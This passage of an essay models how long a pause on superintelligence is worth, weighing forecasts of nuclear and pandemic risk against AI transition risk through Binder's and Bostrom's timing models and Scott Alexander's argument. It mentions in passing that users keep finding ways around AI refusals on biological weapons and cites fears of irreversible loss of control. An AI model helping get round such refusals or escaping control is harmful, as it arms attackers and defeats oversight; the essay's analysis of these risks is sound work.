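Superforecasters think nuclear war is five times as likely as an engineered pathogen to kill a tenth of humanity, but Ord thinks engineered pandemics are 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different outcomes. A nuclear war could kill billions and still leave many survivors in places that no missile hit, whereas someone could in principle design a virus to reach almost everyone. Shulman and Thornley note that Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 percent, so he expects humanity to fail to recover from only one such war in fifty.

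The effect is even stronger for natural pathogens. Among non-AI causes, the superforecasters ranked them second most likely to kill a tenth of humanity, behind nuclear war and ahead of engineered pathogens, but least likely to cause extinction. Funders who want to prevent mass death therefore have good reason to prepare for a pandemic like the 1918 influenza, while those concerned only with extinction would spend nearly all their money on other risks.

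It is uncertain whether the experts considered nuclear war or biological risk more likely to cause extinction. Williams writes that every group in the tournament thought nuclear war more likely. But a reader's comment on the institute's announcement gives the experts' median for nuclear extinction as 0.55 percent, below the 1 percent for engineered pathogens. Only seven biorisk specialists answered, so the order could reverse if one or two of them changed their estimates.

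The tournament did not measure the risk of unrecoverable collapse, which lies between mass death and extinction. Removing AI from the superforecasters' catastrophe forecasts in the same way as before leaves a 7 percent chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2100. If one in a hundred of those disasters led to permanent collapse, counting them would barely raise the 0.62 percent extinction figure. If one in ten did, the figure would more than double. The different definitions therefore probably explain some, but not most, of the gap between Ord and the superforecasters. To match his rate, the superforecasters would have to believe that almost every such disaster was unrecoverable, unless they also gave a high probability to outcomes such as permanent tyranny, which need not kill many people.

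The two groups' forecasts are much closer for mass death. Excluding AI, the experts' forecasts give a 9 percent chance that a tenth of humanity dies by 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 7 percent. Both are roughly 0.1 percent a year, or 4 to 5 percent over forty years. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus are more pessimistic. Shulman and Thornley use their forecasts to derive a 7.6 percent chance that an engineered pathogen alone will kill that many people by 2100, more than nine times the superforecasters' figure for the same cause.

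### How wrong the rates could be

We can't tell from the record since 1945 which extinction rate is right, because even at 1 percent a year, ten times Ord's rate, humanity would have had a 44 percent chance of surviving until now. Forecasters can also disagree about risks for which there are records of past disasters. Many of the tournament's teams thought history implied a 20 to 24 percent chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The superforecasters cut this to about 4 percent for natural pathogens, mostly because medicine has improved. The cut may be right, but they chose its size by judgement.

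Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the institute surveyed college graduates, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent. When it gave them examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds instead of a percentage, the median fell to 1 in 15 million. Someone used to thinking in percentages may write 1 percent to mean "very unlikely" without considering 0.01 percent. One of the institute's staff thought the forecasters were less prone to this than the public, which is plausible. But even an effect a hundred-thousandth as large would be as large as the gap between some neighbouring rows in the table of rates. Forecasters also changed their own estimates considerably. The superforecasters' median for extinction by engineered pathogen fell about tenfold between the survey before the tournament and the one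 after it, though fewer people answered the later survey. Using the earlier median would roughly double the lowest hazard rate.

Choosing between the experts' and the superforecasters' forecasts changes the estimate more than any of the corrections for AI. The experts' estimate of the combined risk from the listed causes is 17 times higher than the superforecasters', and their estimate for engineered pathogens alone is 100 times higher. About 42 percent of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out before the end. This suggests that a broader group of specialists might give lower estimates. *Critical review of The Precipice* also argues that Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is much too high. In the tournament, the people who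 best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates for every cause, but superforecasters know each other's thinking well, which could explain much of their success at predicting those answers.

Averaging the groups would not remove these errors. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for nuclear war and pathogens too, so some of the disagreement may come from a general tendency to expect disaster or to doubt it. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasion, barely changed either side's estimates.

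Near-term results have not shown whether experts or superforecasters are more reliable. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on the 38 questions that already had answers. Experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both did much better than the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. They also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

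The institute found no meaningful link between accuracy on these questions and long-run estimates of risk. The tournament therefore offers little support for using the superforecasters' low rate on the basis of their record. The experts forecast AI progress better, but that doesn't show they are right about viruses either.

We won't be able to settle the disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts by waiting, either. Counting only causes other than AI, the superforecasters gave a 99.4 percent chance that nothing terrible would happen before 2100, and the experts gave 96.9 percent. Seventy-eight safe years would therefore raise the odds in favour of the lower risk estimate by less than 3 percent.

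## Working out how long a delay is worth

Governments would have to choose the length of a delay well before anyone knew which estimate of the hazard rate was right. Each year of delay exposes people to another year of background risk but also gives researchers another year to reduce the transition risk. A short calculation shows when the added background risk equals the reduction in transition risk.

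### The basic model

Binder published the simplest model of this problem in 2021, as Bostrom notes in his paper on timing. The model assumes that, during the delay, other dangers cause an existential catastrophe at a constant hazard rate, d. Superintelligence built today would cause one with probability p0, and safety research lowers that probability by a proportion g each year. If superintelligence doesn't cause a catastrophe, it ends all other existential risk. The aim is to find the delay, T years, that gives the best chance of surviving both dangers.

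The chance of getting through T years of background risk is exp(−dT), where exp means the number 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. For small rates this is almost the same as (1 − h)^T, the formula used earlier. After T years the transition risk has fallen to p0 × exp(−gT). The chance of surviving both is therefore

exp(−dT) × (1 − p0 × exp(−gT)).

To find the best T, compare what one more year gains and costs. If the transition risk now stands at p, another year of research reduces it by about g × p. Another year of waiting costs d × (1 − p), because a nuclear war or pandemic takes away only the success that people would otherwise have had. Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger. The two are equal when

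p = d / (d + g),

and setting the derivative of the survival formula to zero gives the same answer. The transition risk reaches that level after (1/g) × ln(p0 × (d + g)/d) years. If it starts below that level, any delay lowers the chance of survival.

Suppose the transition risk is 20 percent today, safety research cuts it by 5 percent a year, and background risk is 0.1 percent a year. In the first year of delay, research lowers the transition risk by about 1 percentage point. Background risk removes 0.1 percent of an 80 percent chance of success, or 0.08 points, so the gain is twelve times the loss. The gain shrinks as the transition risk falls. After 46 years the transition risk is 2 percent, and the gain and loss from another year are each about 0.1 points. Delaying until then gives a 94 percent chance of survival, compared with 80 percent with no delay.

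| Background risk per year | Transition risk at which to proceed | Best delay | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 percent | 0.02 percent | 138 years | 99.8 percent |
| 0.02 percent | 0.4 percent | 78 years | 98 percent |
| 0.05 percent | 1 percent | 60 years | 96 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 2 percent | 46 years | 94 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 9 percent | 16 years | 84 percent |
| 1.25 percent or more | 20 percent or more | None | 80 percent |

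The first row uses the lowest estimate derived from the forecasting tournament, the second uses one of the middle estimates, and Ord's figure is close to the fourth row. With any of these estimates, a 20 percent transition risk that falls by 5 percent a year justifies waiting for decades. The length of the wait also depends on the starting transition risk. If the background risk is 0.1 percent, someone who puts the transition risk at 95 percent should wait 78 years, and someone who puts it below 2 percent should not wait at all.

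Most of the benefit of a delay comes in its early years. With a background risk of 0.1 percent, a twenty-year delay raises the chance of survival to 91 percent, the forty-year treaty raises it to more than 93 percent, and even a century-long delay gives 90 percent. Ending the delay ten years too soon or too late therefore makes little difference, but misjudging the background risk can matter a lot. If governments assumed 0.1 percent and waited 46 years when the true rate was 0.5 percent, the chance of survival would be 78 percent, slightly worse than with no delay. The opposite mistake does less harm, since waiting only 16 years when the true rate is 0.1 percent gives 90 percent instead of 94.

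### Why lower background risk supports a longer pause

Halving background risk from 0.1 to 0.05 percent a year lengthens the best delay from 46 to 60 years and raises the chance of survival from about 94 to 96 percent. Nearly all of that gain would come even if the delay stayed at 46 years, because people would be safer while they waited. The extra 14 years add only about 0.3 percentage points.

People who want a long pause therefore have good reason to support work on nuclear and biological risk.

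Lower background risk may also help a pause last, because a government that feels safer has less reason to abandon a treaty early. Binder pointed out that a government worried about its own survival will use a higher hazard rate than humanity's, because a war could destroy one country without destroying the rest of the world. If a government puts its own chance of destruction at 1 percent a year, with the same 20 percent transition risk and 5 percent progress, its best delay is under four years, while humanity's may be 46.

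### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom (2026) uses nearly the same formula but arrives at much shorter delays. He counts only people now alive, so the harm from waiting is that some of them die, from any cause, before superintelligence can help them. He assumes the average person has 40 years left and converts this to a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. In his model, a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

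Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, people can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years on average, and without it they can expect 40. Launching is therefore better whenever x is below 97 percent. This comparison leaves out the option of waiting, so it doesn't show that launching immediately is better than launching later. The limit also depends on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33 percent if superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years.

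When he allows waiting, the best delay depends on how quickly safety improves. With progress of 10 percent a year, a starting risk of 20 percent justifies a delay of eight months, one of 50 percent about nine years, and one of 95 percent more than fifteen years. Much faster progress shortens the delay because the safety work is finished sooner, and very slow progress often shortens it too because waiting reduces the risk very little.

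Ordinary death explains almost all of the gap between his results and the basic model's. With a 20 percent starting risk and 10 percent progress, replacing his 2.5 percent death rate with a background risk of 0.1 percent lengthens the best delay from eight months to 29 years.

His death rate is also too high for the first years of a delay. He uses a constant 2.5 percent a year, which gives the right average lifespan, but most people now alive are young or middle-aged. The 170,000 deaths a day that he cites come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. Using the actual death rate in his formula lengthens the delay from eight months to roughly ten years, so even someone who counts only existing people could support a pause of that length.

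Bostrom's preferred version divides the future into phases. While developers are still building advanced AI, safety improves at a moderate pace because researchers cannot yet study the finished system. Once it exists, they can test it and use it to speed up their work. He supposes that risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that. The first sixteen months would cut the risk nearly in half. At the 5 percent rate, the following five years would remove less than a quarter of what remained.

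In one of Bostrom's scenarios, developers need five years to build the system. The best pause after they finish is nine months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and sixteen months if it starts at 50 percent. If they could also choose how fast to build it, they should often hurry, to reach the productive months sooner. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In these scenarios, he also discounts the value of future years by 3 percent a year.

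The forty-year treaty would halt AI in the first of these phases, when Bostrom expects safety research to achieve less per year. But the later phase may be more dangerous. He warns that AI just short of the most advanced kind could help more people make biological weapons, enable huge swarms of armed drones, destabilise politics or make a major war more likely. When he doubles the death rate during the pause, the nine months shrink to under four, although the sixteen-month pause stays the same. Governments choosing when to halt AI may therefore have to accept more danger in return for better safety research.

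### Counting people who do not exist yet

On an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, ordinary deaths during a delay matter far less than the chance that humanity survives. If humanity could last another million years, a 46-year delay would use up less than 0.005 percent of its future, and in the worked example it would raise the chance of having that future by 14 percentage points. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be the best choice on this view if they reduce existential risk.

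Häggström objects that most people do not value only their own years of life. Bostrom thinks people's concern for each other roughly cancels out, since a grandmother might want to wait for her grandchild's sake while the grandchild might want to hurry for hers. But he counts only people now alive, which leaves out Häggström's concern for future generations. Häggström also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. That seems reasonable, though it applies in some degree to a long pause too, since people who are old or dying might refuse to wait.

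Another critic, commenting on the online version of the paper, argued that Bostrom's reasoning implies every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the view as a complete guide to what is right, but thinks it may be part of a more complicated ethics. He added that governments already care much more about present citizens than about people who might live in the distant future. He also accepted that if people became safe both individually and collectively, even those who count only existing people should favour a much slower pace.

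Modest concern for future people lengthens the best delay in his model considerably. One reader reran the model assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With a 20 percent starting risk and 10 percent progress, the best delay rose from eight months to eleven years, and people could still expect to live 1,008 years. If they would give up half, the delay was at least 28 years in every case tested.

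*The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that the impersonal case for delay depends on ethical assumptions that are not strictly utilitarian. If AIs replaced humanity and went on to live good lives, a utilitarian who counts all minds equally might not regard human extinction as the loss of nearly all future value. A utilitarian could still support delay by arguing that the AIs would not be conscious in a way that matters, or would cause immense suffering. The objection has little force for anyone who values humanity's survival for its own sake.

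### If safety research is slow or stops

The model assumes that safety research reduces the transition risk by the same proportion every year. Nobody has measured that proportion, and it affects the best delay more than most plausible corrections to the background rate would. With a 20 percent starting risk and 0.1 percent background risk a year, if research cuts the transition risk by 20 percent a year, the best delay is 18 years and the chance of survival is 98 percent. If research cuts it by only 1 percent a year, the best delay is 79 years and the chance of survival is 84 percent. Below 0.4 percent a year, any delay lowers the chance of survival.

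Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a much faster rate. In his main scenario, a leading developer that puts all its computing power into safety research halves the danger every 2.9 months, whereas progress of 5 percent a year takes 14 years to halve it. At Gan's rate, the best delay in the basic model would be about two years. But he fits the rate to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats the true rate as unknown.

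In his calculations, this uncertainty limits what a regulator can promise. Suppose a regulator wants to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1 percent a month and delay AI by no more than a year. Safety research must then be at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. If it is less productive, the regulator must accept either more risk or a longer delay.

A moratorium could also slow progress on safety. Gan distinguishes two kinds of pause. In one, developers move their chips from building stronger models to safety research. In the other, they use all their chips to serve customers, so researchers learn nothing new about safety while the danger from models already in use continues. A treaty that closed the laboratories and scattered their staff might have the same result. In the worked example, the transition risk would still be 20 percent after forty years without progress,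 and background risk would have lowered the chance of survival from 80 to 77 percent. Anyone who proposes a long pause should therefore explain who will do the safety research, which models they will work on, and who will pay.

### If other technologies advance while AI is halted

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses a hazard rate that depends on the level of technology, rather than a constant one. A given level may include both the ability to engineer pathogens and the ability to detect and treat them. The total risk is the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, summed over all levels. Passing through every level twice as fast therefore halves the total risk.

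This gives a strong argument against halting all technological progress. If the hazard stays fixed above zero, a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Going back to an earlier state of technology would not solve the problem either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the dangers of biotechnology again.

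Their second argument is that people spend more on safety as they grow richer. They suppose that new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people give up some consumption for safety, for example by banning a risky product or paying for pandemic detection. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and their future is worth more, so they spend a larger share on safety. If this effect is strong enough, the hazard first rises and then falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that writers had mostly asserted such a temporary "time of perils" without defending it strongly. Their own defence depends on governments responding sensibly to danger. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the least risk is usually above zero and may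 be high.

None of this shows that halting AI alone would be dangerous. The 2024 paper's first result applies only to a change of speed that affects every technology equally. The paper also gives an example of uneven change, in which the hazard depends on dangerous technologies and on safety measures that improve at their own fixed pace. Humanity may survive if the dangerous technologies advance slowly enough for the safety measures to keep up, but if only the dangerous technologies speed up enough, the total risk grows without limit and catastrophe becomes certain.

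Halting AI alone would also leave other technologies advancing, and the effect depends on how AI would have changed them. If AI would mainly have helped people design pathogens and weapons, a halt would give vaccines and arms control time to catch up. If it would mainly have helped defenders, dangerous biology would keep advancing without the best protection against it. Economic growth would probably be slower without advanced AI, so any effect of wealth on safety would take longer to appear.

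In the basic model, the best delay depends heavily on whether background risk rises or falls. Suppose the risk starts at 0.05 percent a year and rises by 0.005 percentage points every year as biology advances. It would reach 0.25 percent after forty years, and the best delay would fall from 60 years to about 32. If the risk instead starts at 0.1 percent, and better medicine and arms control halve it every twenty years, the best delay would be about 150 years, with a 97 percent chance of survival. So if other dangers fall without advanced AI, as the argument from wealth suggests they might, that supports a longer pause.

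### If success leaves some danger behind

The basic model also assumes that successful superintelligence ends all background risk. If some risk remained every year forever, humanity's chance of surviving forever would be zero, so the aim has to change to surviving as long as possible on average. Bostrom's formula can do this, with humanity's hazard rates in place of individual death rates. If success lowers the hazard from d to d1, people should wait until the transition risk has fallen to

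(d − d1) / (d + g).

If superintelligence would only halve the background risk in the worked example, from 0.1 to 0.05 percent a year, the best delay would rise from 46 to 60 years, because success would be worth less. If it left that risk unchanged, hurrying would not improve the chance of survival.

Even successful AI might raise the chance of extinction each year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a scenario in which it does this by speeding up economic growth without reducing existential risk. How much of this risk a society should accept depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, society should accept very little, however much AI would speed up growth.

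## Testing the claim that only advanced AI can remove the other risks

Some critics of a long pause believe that only a successful superintelligence would remove the other risks. Their argument has three premises.

1. Existential risk from sources other than advanced AI is substantial and rising.
2. People will not contain it without advanced AI.
3. An aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably acts as people intend, would contain it.

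Conclusion: a long delay may cost more safety than it buys.

Someone could accept all three premises and still favour a delay of twenty years, because the conclusion leaves open how long is too long.

### Alexander's version

The blogger Scott Alexander made the case in *Pause For Thought*, his 2023 essay on an online debate about pausing AI. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 percent. Without AI, he thought it more likely than not that within a hundred years people would be either dead or "careening towards Venezuela". He thought synthetic biology was the most likely cause of death. If people escaped that, he expected slower dangers to impoverish the world: technological and economic stagnation, more authoritarian governments, and collapsing birth rates.

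Alexander usually spends little time worrying about the slow dangers because he thinks they need a few generations to reach crisis level, and he expects new technology to transform the world well before then. A permanent ban on AI would take away that way out. He thinks the only other technology that could do as much is human genetic enhancement, which he considers even easier to ban.

He still favoured some pauses, writing that short, well-designed ones could make AI much safer without adding much risk of social collapse. He was willing to try a pause timed for just before AI became dangerous, or one that lasted until regulators were ready. A pause could be strict if many countries joined, but should otherwise be mild enough that the United States did not fall behind hostile rivals. He also doubted that anyone could hold AI back for very long. The forecasting tool he used predicted advanced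 AI in 2040, and even drastic limits on computing power delayed it only to 2070.

His 20 percent is the chance that the world is destroyed, while his 50 percent also includes a decline from which people might recover. The 50 percent covers a whole century, and most proposed pauses would be shorter. Spread evenly over the century, that risk is 0.7 percent a year, or 24 percent over the forty-year treaty. This rate is more than seven times Ord's, and an unknown share of it comes from the slow dangers.

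### Whether the other risks are large and growing

The evidence Alexander links to for the slow dangers is weaker than his conclusion requires. One link is to his own earlier essay on falling birth rates, in which he expected that the world's population would still be growing slightly in 2100. Another describes the rising cost of services, which is largely a side effect of other industries becoming more productive.

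The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If women everywhere then had 1.5 children on average, the population would halve roughly every sixty years and take about two centuries to fall to one billion, its level around 1800. New ideas might come more slowly long before that, because there would be fewer researchers. But very little of this would happen during a delay that ended in 2067.

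Economic decline can come much faster. Venezuela's economy shrank by about three quarters in less than a decade, and millions of people left. If the whole world declined together, people would have no better-off country to move to. Even so, Alexander gives no reason to think recovery would be impossible.

A permanent world tyranny, by contrast, would be an existential catastrophe. Alexander thinks it silly to worry that an AI treaty would produce one, because global treaties usually fail by going unsigned or by not working. But Nora Belrose, an AI researcher in the same debate, warns in *AI pause will likely backfire* that the world government needed to enforce a ban would greatly raise the risk of permanent tyranny. If she is right, that risk counts against a moratorium, but it comes from enforcement and so would not arise in a plateau.

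Matthew Barnett, who wrote *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* for the debate, argued that Alexander was inconsistent, because anyone who takes a slide into totalitarianism and poverty seriously should not dismiss the possibility that governments will attempt a clumsy global ban on AI. Alexander replied that governments often stop things by making them annoying to do. Regulation might slow research so much that civilisation loses its ability to advance before anyone builds advanced AI. He thought this unlikely, but more likely than a global police state. If it happened, the slow dangers would turn a pause meant to be temporary into a permanent one.

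The slow dangers probably matter more for their effect on other risks than for the harm they do directly. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that war, poverty and climate change could make countries less able to cooperate and more willing to gamble on risky technology. A government short of money and trust is also less likely to pay for vaccine factories or let inspectors into its laboratories.

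Dangerous biology supports the first premise much better. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review from 2025, judges it likely that further breakthroughs will make more devastating weapons possible. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, an online essay from 2026, compares the present to 1900, when there was no risk of nuclear winter because nobody knew how to build nuclear weapons. It argues that nobody in 2026 can make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but that people will probably know how within a hundred years, with or without AI.

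One reader of the essay suspects that some states have had the ability to end the world for decades and have never used it because no state wants to kill its own people too. The danger, in this reader's view, is that the ability will spread to groups that do want to end the world, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The reader disagrees with the essay about when the danger began but agrees that it will grow.

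### What people have contained without advanced AI

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against the disease in 1967, with help from both the Soviet Union and the United States, and the last natural infection came ten years later. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

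David Manheim, another participant in the 2023 debate, argued that international limits can work, citing arms treaties, the slow spread of nuclear weapons, and the bans on human cloning and ozone-destroying CFCs. *Pause For Thought* also reports his view that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims. A third participant, Gerald Monroe, drew the opposite lesson from nuclear history because several countries built the bomb anyway.

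There have also been serious failures. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty still has no inspectors. The last agreement limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and the remaining arsenals could still kill billions. Covid-19 should have led to large investments in clean air and monitoring sewage for new pathogens. The reader who raised Aum Shinrikyo argues that it mostly did not, and that the United States is less ready for a pandemic than before, with smaller budgets and less trust in health officials.

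The successes all involved problems with features that made them easier to control. Smallpox patients had a visible rash, the vaccine worked well, and the virus had no animal host. Bomb-makers need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which usually comes from large plants that satellites can photograph. A few chemical companies made most CFCs and could sell substitutes. By contrast, someone could engineer a pathogen in a small laboratory with the same equipment that medical researchers use. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that if future techniques let almost anyone cause a catastrophe, preventing it might take universal surveillance or far better cooperation between countries.

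So the second premise is weak for nuclear weapons, where people without advanced AI have already reduced the danger and could reduce it further. It is stronger for engineered pathogens, because nobody has yet had to control such a cheap and widely available means of mass killing.

People could still limit the damage from attacks they fail to prevent. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, estimates in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that cleaner indoor air, immediate warning of infection and a modest boost to people's immune defences could together cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of ten to twenty. This estimate is rough and depends on wide adoption, but if it is nearly right, these measures could stop most airborne outbreaks without anyone knowing who started them.

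Existing AI could also help with monitoring and vaccine design. During a delay of several decades, people might also make their descendants more intelligent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that this could favour safety, because developers can build AI by trial and error, but making it safe may take more foresight. Children conceived this way in 2035 would not be experienced researchers until the 2060s, so they could help only near the end of the forty-year treaty.

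### Whether AI would make biology safer

The third premise can look true by definition because, as *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* reasons, an aligned superintelligence would not be a danger itself and, being superintelligent, could eliminate the remaining dangers. But it has to be built first, and *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that the steps toward building it are dangerous.

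Developers can train their models to refuse to help with biological weapons. According to the essay, users keep finding ways around refusals, and at least one competitor will probably release a less careful model, but the more serious problem is that AI speeds up biology as a whole. Someone who wants to kill everyone cannot do it in 2026 because the science does not exist. Once other researchers have advanced the science, that person could use it even if every AI refused to discuss weapons. If AI produces a century of progress in ten years, an ability that people would otherwise have reached by 2126 could arrive by 2036.

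The essay concedes that the biological risk in 2036 with AI might be no higher than in 2126 without it. But rapid progress would leave people far less time to prepare, because it would shorten the period between leading scientists foreseeing a dangerous technique and amateurs being able to use it. That period normally lasts years, which governments can use to pass laws and build defences. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for faster progress would not apply if passing laws and building vaccine factories still took as long as they do now.

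Even if an aligned superintelligence then arrived, human scientists who kept their freedom could still use what they knew to build weapons. The essay therefore concludes that AI could remove the risk only by controlling all of science, and in practice nearly everything else. An elected government might control the AI while the AI controlled everyone else, but people would then have a say in their lives only when they voted.

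Biological risk is lowest if AI goes quickly from speeding up science to controlling everything, but that leaves little time to make it safe. A slower transition gives researchers more time to work on safety but prolongs the period in which biology advances without protection. The physicist Michael Nielsen raises a related worry in *ASI existential risk* (2025), where he argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence gives people and the lower barriers to dangerous technology, whether or not any AI escapes control.

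One of several readers who challenged the essay objected that it assumes AI will speed up biological research but not the work of managing that research. The reader pointed to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. Mythos can help attackers, but a gradual release lets defenders use it first and repair the flaws it finds.

The comparison with software may not carry over to biology. A company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, whereas a vaccine has to be tested and manufactured before the public can get it. The reader who mentioned Aum Shinrikyo, though hostile to the essay's argument, concedes that defenders probably have the advantage in software but that the evidence so far in biology "isn't encouraging". This reader also thinks the threat goes beyond human disease, since an attacker could release organisms that damage the ecosystems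 people depend on.

Another reader agreed that speeding up all of science increases biological risk but thought there were options besides speeding AI up or stopping it. Developers could choose training data and applications that help governments watch for dangerous materials and detect outbreaks early. The reader thought this probably would not work forever but could give people a lot more time. A system built only for biological monitoring would also be less useful to a government that wanted to watch its citizens. However, the suggestion does little to support the case against a pause, because a moratorium could allow such systems. If they work well, people may be able to contain the risk without superintelligence, which weakens the second premise.

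Another objection is that the essay's reasoning would condemn most science. The internet made extremists easier to recruit and helped them find partners, equipment and technical papers. The same reader who discussed Aum Shinrikyo guesses that it at least quadrupled the relevant risks, yet few people would have wanted to shut it down in 1995. This is a good objection to banning AI because of biological risk alone, but the essay argues only that hurrying AI is a bad way to reduce that risk. The internet example is compatible with this claim, because people can value the internet without believing that it protected them from bioterrorism. The essay takes no position on whether general biology does more harm than good.

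The essay is less convincing about control, because its standard is reducing the risk to zero. An AI that could design a vaccine within days might make an extinction-level pandemic much less likely without controlling every laboratory. That would give people some reason to want superintelligence sooner, but a weaker one than if it eliminated the risk.

Alexander's comparison also assumes that waiting means giving up a safe superintelligence. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, asked him to consider that alignment might never succeed. If alignment is impossible, the only thing a delay postpones is a disaster, and people have to manage the other risks themselves, however hard that is.

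### How long a delay the argument rules out

The basic timing model favours some delay even with Alexander's own figures. The table starts from his 20 percent estimate of the risk from AI, assumes as before that safety research cuts that risk by 5 percent a year, and spreads the other risks evenly over the century.

| Risk per century without AI, counted as existential | Rate per year | Best delay | Longest delay that beats none |
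|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's full 50 percent | 0.7 percent | 10 years | 22 years |
| Half of Alexander's figure | 0.3 percent | 26 years | 76 years |
| Ord's 8.7 percent | 0.09 percent | 48 years | About 245 years |

The top row overstates the case for hurrying because it counts every severe decline as equivalent to extinction and spreads the slow dangers evenly over time, although Alexander expects them to take generations. Someone who agreed with him about biology but thought half of his 50 percent consisted of recoverable declines should prefer the forty-year treaty to no delay, but ending it after 26 years would be better.

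Estimates of AI risk may also have risen since 2023. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had long believed that AI would arrive fairly gradually and that people could make it safe, but now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. He gave no percentage there, but if the starting risk were 50 percent instead of 20, the best delay in the top row would rise from 10 to 28 years.

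*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (Stephen McAleese, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion with different numbers. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research lowers this by about one percentage point. He puts the risk from existing dangers, such as nuclear war and climate change, at only about 0.003 percent a year. He calculates that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could wait a thousand years to build superintelligence without accumulating much risk from them.

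Using Ord's estimates, McAleese puts the combined risk this century from engineered pandemics and other new technologies at about 8 percent, close to the risk from AI. Spread evenly, that is roughly 0.08 percent a year, about a twelfth of the reduction in AI risk he expects from a year of safety research. By his figures, it is therefore better to wait about fifty years, until the AI risk is almost gone. McAleese advises against delays of hundreds or thousands of years.

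He also considers building superintelligence early, so that it could guide people through the arrival of the other technologies. People might then face one great danger instead of several, but they would have less time to make the AI safe. McAleese prefers to slow the riskiest technologies and speed up protective ones, which Bostrom calls differential technological development. If governments also slowed the most dangerous work in biology, they could delay AI for longer without facing the dangers of that work first.

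The case against a long delay therefore depends mostly on how soon people learn to engineer a pathogen that could end humanity, how many people could then do it, and whether defences without advanced AI would be enough. The case is strong against a permanent ban or a delay in which safety research stops, but weak against a delay of ten or twenty years in which that research continues. Against a forty-year delay, it succeeds only if biological risk is closer to Alexander's estimate than to Ord's, or if research makes AI safer only very slowly.

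## Preparing for nuclear war during a delay

The long decline in the world's stock of nuclear warheads had nearly stopped by late 2026. If a delay began then, arsenals would be about to grow again, and no treaty would limit the two largest.

### Arsenals and treaties in late 2026

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that nine countries held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were available for use, roughly 130 more than a year before, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all of them American or Russian, are on missiles that crews can launch at short notice. The world total has fallen since the Cold War because Russia and the United States scrapped old warheads faster than countries deployed new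 ones, but SIPRI expects it to start rising soon.

China is adding warheads faster than any other country. It has about 620, and by 2030 it could have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States. But even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter as many as either country has. France is also enlarging its arsenal, and France and Britain no longer publish their warhead numbers.

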